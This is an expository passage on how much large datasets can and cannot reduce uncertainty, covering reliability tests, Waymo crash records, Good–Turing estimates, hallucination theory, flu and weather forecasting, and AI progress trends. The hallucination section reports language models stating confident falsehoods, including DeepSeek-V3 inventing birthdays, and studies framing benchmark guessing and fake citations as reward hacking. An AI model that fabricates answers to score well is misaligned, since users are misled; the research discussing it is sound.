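All the bounds and error bars so far concern an average, but someone who wants to automate a task may need to know whether the model will get it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

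The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered each question six times. From these answers, the Google researchers estimated the probability that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times. The measure is strict because a single wrong answer out of six cuts a question's contribution to a third. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers avoid the wrong one.

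The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The last column below shows what the stricter score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
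| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than they would have if their errors had been independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on questions they repeatedly got wrong. Across the variants in a family, however, failures were nearly independent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, only about 3 points higher than it would have if failing one question had no bearing on the other three. Passing one version of an easy question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the next.

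With only 136 families, the scores have wide margins. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% has a 95% margin of 4.3 points and GPT-6.2 Sol's 86.9% has one of 5.2, so their intervals overlap. (A paired comparison would be more informative.)

The 86% is also not an estimate of reliability on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. This made the set harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Human raters made mistakes too. They were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final set, even though the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four raters solved.

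## Rare cases and small groups within large datasets

A large dataset can give a precise average for a whole population and still contain almost no information about a particular kind of person or event. In a blog post, *N is never large* (2005), Andrew Gelman explained that this keeps happening because analysts who have enough data for one question move on to another that needs more. Once a national poll is big enough to give a good estimate for the country, for example, they divide it by sex, region and age, and they can go on dividing until the groups are too small to give good estimates.

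### A million people in a million groups

Each yes/no trait doubles the number of groups. Ten traits divide a million people into 1,024 groups of about 980, roughly the size of an ordinary opinion poll. Twenty traits make 1,048,576 groups, more than the number of people. If everyone fell into a group at random, 39% of the groups would be empty and 37% would contain one person.

Real traits are less evenly distributed. Suppose each of the 20 traits occurs in 10% of people, independently of the others. About 120,000 people then have none of them, which is enough for most analyses. But about 43,000 people have five or more, and each of them shares their exact combination with about two others or fewer, on average. A patient with several uncommon conditions is in this position.

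Zoubin Ghahramani makes a similar point about personalised prediction in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2015). A hospital network or an online shop may hold an enormous number of records but only a few for each patient or customer. He proposes building a model for each person and linking the models, so that each one uses information about similar people. The multilevel model that Gelman, Hill and Yajima recommend for multiple comparisons works this way.

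Borrowing information from other cases reduces uncertainty only so far. Suppose a drug's effect on blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one before-and-after comparison measures the effect on one patient with a standard error of 10. The best estimate gives 20% of the weight to the patient's measurement and 80% to the average of everyone else. Its standard error is 1/√(1/5² + 1/10²), or about 4.5 points. Data from millions more patients can't reduce that unless they help identify traits that predict who responds, but sixteen before-and-after comparisons of the same patient would halve it.

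Astronomers have an extreme version of this problem, because every star or galaxy in a survey has its own unknown true brightness, often with only one noisy measurement of it. Faint objects usually outnumber bright ones, so measurement errors make more faint objects look bright than bright objects look faint. In *Big Data: Handle With Care!*, Tom Loredo (2012) used simulated surveys to show that such errors don't average out as the number of objects grows.

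Mistakes about who belongs to a group also distort results more when the group is small. Caroline Soler, in *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, found that 53% of the blood donors in the Cooperative Election Study, which Meng analysed under its earlier name, were men, while blood centres reported 46%. Careless answers are one possible cause. If 3% of respondents give blood and 1% of the rest tick the box by mistake, about a quarter of the apparent donors aren't donors, however many people take the survey.

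### When the count is zero

Sometimes the event of interest has never happened in the data. The usual standard error is then zero, as it was for the model with 20 right answers out of 20. To get a usable limit, suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of producing the event. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely:

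(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the *rule of three*. For example, if 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333.

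*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

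Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public started using them.

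### Waymo's 271 million miles

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

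| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The first row assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. When the newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of the most serious ones in 2025, it found that a mechanical failure, not the software, caused the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault.

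The evidence on deaths is weak. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles to detect a difference. Its record does include at least one: in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, among them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The last row of the table includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counted there were fatal. At the national rate, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. The 95% interval for an observed count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, and for a count of three from 0.6 to 8.8, so neither would show that Waymo's rate differs from the human one. (The comparison is rough, since the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.)

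Dividing the miles by city shows how quickly even this record runs out. Waymo lists no crash with a serious injury or death in three of its five cities, a reduction of 100% in each. The rule of three gives the highest rate that such a record allows:

| City | Miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
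| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The clean record is good evidence of a lower crash rate in Los Angeles but not in Atlanta, because human drivers there would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

The rule also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but Waymo's software and the roads its cars drove on kept changing. Its cars had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, so nearly two-thirds of the total came in the following year. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, which leaves about 50 million for the latest quarter. Even with no deaths, 50 million miles could only rule out a death rate more than five times the human rate.

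Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers. This is reasonable for judging whether the fleet has been safer so far, but less reassuring about the next software release, which can put the same new fault in every car at once. The results also cover only surface streets, in cities with no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised similar limits, including that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

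The reduction in crashes varies too much by type for the common ones to predict the rare ones. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear ones fell by 48%. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation doesn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but it must be accurate, and it can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman (2025) adds that a low overall rate isn't enough for public acceptance if the cars shift risk onto particular people or drive negligently.

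### The chance of meeting something new

In many problems, nobody has a complete list of the kinds of things that could turn up. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared exactly once.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds: eight sparrows, five pigeons, three crows, a heron, a kestrel, a wren and a jay. Four species appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is 4/20, or 20%.

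To see why this works, remove each bird from the list in turn and check whether its species appears among the other 19. It is missing only for the heron, the kestrel, the wren and the jay. In general, a kind with probability p appears exactly once in N observations with probability N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives

expected share seen once = sum of p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

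The chance that N − 1 observations all miss that kind is (1 − p)^(N−1), so the right-hand side is the expected total probability of the kinds they miss. Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*. The estimate assumes only that the observations are independent draws from one source, so it can be used without knowing how many kinds exist.

The missing mass, which is the combined probability of all kinds not yet seen, shrinks more slowly when many kinds are rare. If a source has a fixed number of equally common kinds, a large sample soon contains them all. Words, surnames and facts have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few are very common and a huge number are individually rare but together make up a substantial share. In a simple model, the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k^a, with a somewhat above 1. After n observations, the unseen kinds are mostly those with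 a probability below about 1/n, and the missing mass falls in proportion to n^(−(a−1)/a). With a = 1.25, the exponent is only −0.2.

| Observations | Missing mass, 10,000 equally common kinds | Missing mass, heavy tail (a = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically zero | 1.7% |

When the distribution has a heavy tail, a thousand times as much data still leaves a quarter of the missing mass. Halevy and colleagues hoped that a billion or so examples would come close to covering every distinction that matters. That is plausible for the first kind of source but much less so for the second.

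### Facts that a language model has never seen

Language models sometimes produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that they state with confidence. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) used the Good–Turing estimate to argue that some hallucinations are a statistical consequence of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

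Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts and rests on these assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a fixed set. No other fact helps to predict it.
- The training text never contains a wrong answer. It gives either the correct one or "I don't know".
- Users' questions come up with the same frequencies as the questions in the training text.

If the training text never answers a question about someone's birthday, the model can only guess, and a guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong. A model that has learned to imitate the text will still give a date about as often as the text would have done. The remaining step is to find how often such questions come up, and Good–Turing supplies the answer: about as often as questions that the training text answers exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

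error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of examples. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated, in a weak sense of calibration.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% wrong after pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text). The formula gives a smaller lower bound on the error rate, which for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million. They also prove that some calibrated method nearly achieves the bound, so it can't be raised much for large N.

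The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is used only to estimate how many facts are missing from it. The model may have memorized every fact that appears once, and the unavoidable errors concern facts that never appear. Adding more text reduces these errors slowly because there are many obscure facts, each of which is rarely mentioned.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports the relationship with simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Repeating about 6% of the training examples made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the δ term in the formula allows.

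The third assumption is the least realistic. Kalai and colleagues say that errors may be even more common when it fails, but errors could also be rarer, because users may mostly ask about famous people whose birthdays appear thousands of times. The theorem also covers only one cause of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version in *Nature*, notes that models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places online. It suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

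### Grading that rewards guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 graded this way.

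Their remedy is to give one point for a right answer, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, give zero for "I don't know", and state this rule in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" only above 75% confidence.

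The *Nature* article tests this idea on four models with 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a simple check against hallucination: the model answers twice, and if the answers disagree, it declines to answer. (When the question stated that errors cost nothing, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.) These are the average scores for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Scoring | Without the check | With the check |
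|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| One point off per error, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| No penalty, rule stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One point off per error, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, adding the check would lower the model's score by seven points, even though the model made far fewer errors. With the rule stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty. But stating the rule alone didn't make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

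*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that this account assumes a model can represent facts and detect when it lacks one, and argues that hallucination comes from the architecture. The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which applies to any method of learning from the text, whatever happens inside the model. It is more relevant to the remedy, because better scoring can only help a model that has some signal that it lacks a fact. The experiment suggests that current models have such a signal, since their two answers disagreed more often when they were wrong, but the negative scores show that they use it poorly.

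*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, pointing out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall the answer in both cases, but an honest reply differs between them.

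Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is limited in practice because people who use these models rarely state how confident an answer needs to be.

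## Predictions about a future that has not been observed

Forecasters use data from one period to make claims about another. However many records they have, they must also assume that the two periods are alike in the ways that matter. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can prove this assumption. Nobody can prove it by logic alone, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread will stop nourishing people tomorrow. Nor can anyone prove it from experience. The future has resembled the past so far, but anyone who treats that record as evidence about tomorrow is already relying on the assumption. Even the weaker claim that a pattern will *probably* continue depends on it, since past frequencies are a guide to future ones only if the assumption holds. Philosophers call this the *problem of induction*.

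Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, added a second difficulty in 1955. He defined a thing as *grue* if it is green and someone has examined it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds first examined after the date. Examining a million more emeralds before the date would leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged under Bayes' rule, because both predict each observation equally well. The preference for green therefore has to come from outside the data. One objection is that the definition of grue mentions a date. Goodman replied that someone who grew up with grue and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date to define green.

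Forecasters assume, without proof, that the process generating the data will stay the same, and then look for signs that it has changed. *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* (Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2016) uses the financial collapse to show what happens when people forget that this is an assumption. Banks had relied on models that assumed an asset's past behaviour was a good guide to its future, or that the values of two assets changed independently.

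### When the source changes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the source of the data a model learned from and the source of the cases people use it on. Write x for a case's inputs and y for its outcome. The source is the joint distribution P(x, y), which equals P(x) × P(y given x), and also P(y) × P(x given y). The main kinds of shift differ in which of these pieces changes. Take software that diagnoses flu from a patient's symptoms and age:

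| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | The clinic starts to see older patients |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Winter ends and flu becomes rare |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | A new virus causes the same symptoms |

Covariate shift is the easiest to handle because analysts can see it in the inputs before they know the outcomes. If people over 80 made up 1% of the old records and make up 20% of the new patients, the analyst can give their old records 20% of the total weight. This works only if the old records include people over 80.

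Label shift can mislead a user even when the software performs as well as before. Suppose it flags 90% of patients who have flu and 5% of those who don't. If 10% of patients have flu, two-thirds of those flagged have it, but if the rate falls to 1%, only 15% of those flagged do. Anyone who knows the new rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic.

Concept shift is the dangerous kind. The old records describe a relationship that no longer exists, and the inputs may look perfectly normal. Only new outcomes can reveal the change, and they may arrive months later. (The rule of three, for events that have never occurred, has the same weakness.)

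### What unlimited past data leaves

Some uncertainty about the future would remain even if the process never changed and the forecaster knew it exactly. Take a random walk whose independent steps have average zero and standard deviation σ. The best forecast of every later value is the current one. After h steps, the forecast is wrong by the sum of h steps that haven't happened yet. Their variances add up to hσ², so

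typical forecast error = σ√h

The width of the forecast error does not depend on n, the length of the record. A longer record lets the forecaster estimate σ, and therefore that width, more accurately, but it does not make the error narrower.

Suppose a pollster surveys a random sample of voters in September to predict the result of a ballot measure 60 days later. If support changes by a random, independent amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, these changes add an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √60, or 1.55 points, however large the sample is.

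| Respondents | Standard error for September (points) | Typical error for November (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 2.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

The last 990,000 respondents improve the November forecast by less than a tenth of a point.

Many series also have a trend, so that the average step is not zero. The usual estimate of the average step is the last value minus the first, divided by n, and its standard error is σ/√n. An error in the average step repeats itself at every future step, which makes the total variance

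σ² × (h + h²/n)

When someone forecasts as far ahead as the record goes back, uncertainty about the trend adds as much variance to the forecast as the future steps do. Measuring more often doesn't improve the estimate of the trend, because it depends only on the two ends of the record. Prices recorded every second for ten years give the same estimate of average growth as the first and last prices alone. If a share index's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points a year.

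Regression leaves a similar remainder. Suppose an outcome follows a straight line plus noise with standard deviation σ. For a new case with input x, the variance of the prediction error is

σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x − average x)² / (n × variance of x)]

The second and third terms come from not knowing the line's exact height and slope. With 100 past cases and a new x three standard deviations from the average, these terms together add 10% to the variance. With a million cases, they add almost nothing. The 1 is the new case's own noise. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a single new observation with a stated probability. At the 95% level, it can therefore never be narrower than about 1.96σ on either side, however many past cases there are.

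This formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, even at values of x where there are no data. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and has reached 5% of a ceiling that nobody knows about. Its true path is an S-shaped *logistic* curve, but a pure exponential curve differs from it by 5% or less over the record so far. Five years later, the exponential forecast is 168% of the ceiling and the true value is 63%. Ten years later, the forecast is 54 times the ceiling. Very precise data could reveal the 5% gap, but three years earlier the gap would have been less than 1%. The two curves are a realistic version of green and grue, and the standard error of the fitted growth rate does not include the chance that the wrong curve was chosen.

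### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many were going to the doctor with flu-like illness. The CDC published such figures from doctors' reports, but about two weeks late. *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020) says that Google's early paper reported 97% accuracy against CDC data. That figure was a correlation of 0.97, which is a weak test of accuracy, because estimates that were always double the true number would have a correlation of 1 with it.

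In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was estimating more than twice the CDC's figure. David Lazer, a political scientist who investigated the failure with three colleagues, put the overestimate at 130% at that winter's peak. The previous winter's estimates had been more than 50% too high. From August 2011 to September 2013, Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

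Part of the problem came from how Google's engineers built the original model. They searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points on flu. If those points had been independent, chance alone would have produced correlations of only about 0.18, even among that many terms. But the points came from a few winters in nine regions, and searches for anything people look up in winter rise and fall with flu. The engineers removed terms about high school basketball by hand, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu. It missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which began in spring, and Google then revised it.

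The later errors looked more like concept shift. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. This is good circumstantial evidence, but nobody outside Google could check it fully because the company never published the search terms the model used.

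A popular alternative explanation was that alarming news made healthy people search. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) compared four large overestimates with accurate estimates from the same countries, and concluded that search data become less reliable the more people search because others are doing so. That may explain some of the peaks, but it can't easily explain two years of nearly constant overestimates, and the model had not made such errors during earlier flu scares.

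The most damaging comparison was with a simple forecast from the CDC's own older figures and the time of year. Here the average error is in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even CDC data that were three weeks old predicted current flu better than Flu Trends did. But the last row shows that the searches did contain useful information when regularly compared with the CDC's counts. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) built on this by combining past flu data with public search data, and outperformed every earlier model that used Google searches, including the latest version of Flu Trends. ARGO is refitted every week to the most recent two years of data, so it can adapt when people change how they search, but it discards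 older data that might still be useful.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) replied to other researchers in a paper titled *Twitter*, stressing that these problems are not inherent in big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters can also test how a model performs outside the range of its training data by removing the extremes from that data. AI weather models suit this test well. They learn from reconstructions of several decades of past weather and advance the forecast a few hours at a time without solving the equations of physics. The worst events they will have to forecast may not be in that record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, define *gray swans* as plausible extreme events that nobody has observed.

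In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained several versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an average score would not have revealed any difference. But the version trained without strong storms did not extrapolate from weaker ones and could not accurately forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

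Other versions were trained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. These had some success with category 5 storms there, presumably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A study of the 2024 downpour in Dubai, also led by Sun, had similar results. The storm brought twice as much rain as any in the region's training data, yet the AI model GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast drew on comparable storms in other parts of the world, and found no sign that it extrapolated from weaker ones. Whether an event is "outside the data" therefore depends on which other cases the model can treat as similar.

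Record-breaking weather can test how AI models handle unseen conditions without retraining them. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared leading AI models with the best physics-based forecast on weather that broke records for heat, cold or wind. The physics-based forecast was more accurate at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. The physics-based forecast has an advantage because its equations still apply at temperatures never measured at a given location.

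An event can be unusual without being intense. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on the rare cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

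Newer models have reduced the concern but not removed it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three models that produce probabilities, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use beat the leading physics-based set of forecasts by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is strong evidence that AI forecasts are valuable in dangerous weather. It doesn't overturn Sun's result, because the models had trained on strong storms. Even after further training on sharper data, the models also produced storms with intensities close to those in the older reconstructed weather, which blurs the strongest winds.

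Hakim and Agrawal suggest generating the missing cases. They used a weather model to search for small changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would make it a worse storm. Some changes sent it west into the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as training data, but they would pass on any errors in the weather model.

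### Chaos and the range of a forecast

Fiona's altered path is an example of *chaos*, in which small differences at the start grow into large ones. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data: the End of the Scientific Method?*, argue that no dataset is big enough for a system this sensitive to errors. They also point out that in many complex systems extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If human heights followed the *Lorentz distribution*, with the same centre as now and a spread of 10 centimetres, about 3% of people would be taller than 2.75 metres. The average of n draws from that distribution scatters exactly as widely as a single draw, so the √n rule fails completely. (The median of the same draws does settle down at the usual rate, which makes this problem less hopeless than they suggest.)

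Their argument from chaos needs some arithmetic to show how much it rules out. Suppose the error in the starting conditions is e, and errors double every D days. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit E, which takes

T = D × log₂(E/e)

Errors in large-scale weather forecasts double in roughly a day and a half. Starting conditions that are ten times as accurate therefore extend the forecast by 3.3 doubling times, or about five days. Gaining that accuracy by averaging independent measurements would take a hundred times as many of them. In this formula more data always help, but each additional day of forecast multiplies the total amount of data needed.

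The real atmosphere is harder to predict because errors double faster at smaller scales, in hours or less for a thunderstorm. Each further halving of the initial error then extends the forecast by less than the last, so the range of forecasts can have a finite limit however good the measurements become. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this limit is about two weeks for day-to-day weather outside the tropics. They also calculated that a tenfold reduction in the initial error would extend the range of forecasts at the time by up to five days.

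Chaos limits how far ahead the weather can be forecast, but forecasters had not reached that limit by 2015. A review that year by Peter Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier, and that forecasts had been improving at about this rate for decades. The gains came from better measurements, better models and faster computers.

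Succi and Coveney went further and claimed that machine learning is useless from the outset for many chaotic systems, because it relies on smooth relationships and these systems are fractal. They named weather forecasting and protein folding as problems that remained very hard. By the end of 2023, machine-learning models were predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and GraphCast had beaten the best single physics-based weather forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Their argument is weak where it infers from chaos that the relationships to be learned are not smooth. The atmosphere a few hours from now depends quite smoothly on the atmosphere now. AI weather models learn this short-term relationship, and the sensitivity to small differences builds up over many steps.

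They were right that data and theory would work best together. AI models learn from reconstructed weather, which a physics-based model produces by turning scattered measurements into a complete picture of the globe. AI models may also be a poor guide to the limits of forecasting. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny initial errors grew more slowly than they should in the AI model Pangu-Weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses whether such behaviour is a strength or a flaw in models that forecast accurately.

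### How often prediction intervals contain the outcome

The *coverage* of a set of intervals is the share that contain the intended value. In 2002, Rob Hyndman and colleagues measured it for a standard family of forecasting methods, using series from forecasting competitions, where organisers hold back the latest values. Intervals designed for 95% coverage contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time. Hyndman later listed four sources of uncertainty: the random noise, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process continues as before. The usual formulas account only for the random noise.

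Better coverage is possible. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields, the two most accurate methods produced 95% intervals that contained the outcome very nearly 95% of the time. Both methods learned from many series at once. This result is impressive, but it mostly measures performance in ordinary times because so many of the series were ordinary.

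Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US states, made by 24 teams between August 2020 and December 2021. Most models did better than repeating the latest figure. But when cases were rising in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave, and hospitals most needed a warning, the share of 95% intervals that contained the reported number of cases fell below 50%.

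Average coverage can hide periods when forecasts often fail. If intervals contain the outcome 99% of the time in nine calm weeks out of ten and 50% of the time in the remaining week, their average coverage is 94%. Failures also cluster, because a new variant makes the forecasts for dozens of states wrong at once. Fifty state forecasts are then closer to one test of the method than to fifty. Similarly, in the 2015 British general election, the seat intervals published by the website FiveThirtyEight missed the results for all four of the largest parties.

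Conformal methods can restore average coverage under drift by widening prediction intervals when recent errors have been large, but they adjust only after the first misses.

### Extending the trends in AI progress

Several measures of AI progress have followed fairly steady trends for years, and people extend those trends to plan ahead. METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measured it for 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the first model that could handle tasks taking a person a month (167 working hours).

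They warned that this interval left out future changes in the trend. Most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from whether the result applied to real work. They also showed that the forecast depends much more on the trend's slope than on its level. Month-long tasks would arrive about seven months later than forecast if every measured horizon were twice the true one, but almost five years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

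The estimated slope depends heavily on where the line starts. METR (2026) gave several answers in January, after enlarging the set of tasks to 228:

| Models used, by release date | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

All three are reasonable descriptions of the past, but over two years they imply growth by factors of about 13, 48 and 300. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

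A working month is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Reaching it would take until about September 2027 at the new rate, or mid-2028 at the old one, and both dates are before the 80% interval begins. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but the interval looks too late, for the reason the paper gave. The paper's alternative calculation, which used only the trend of 2024 and 2025, put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. That calculation now looks better, although the paper expressed much less confidence in it because it was based on six models.

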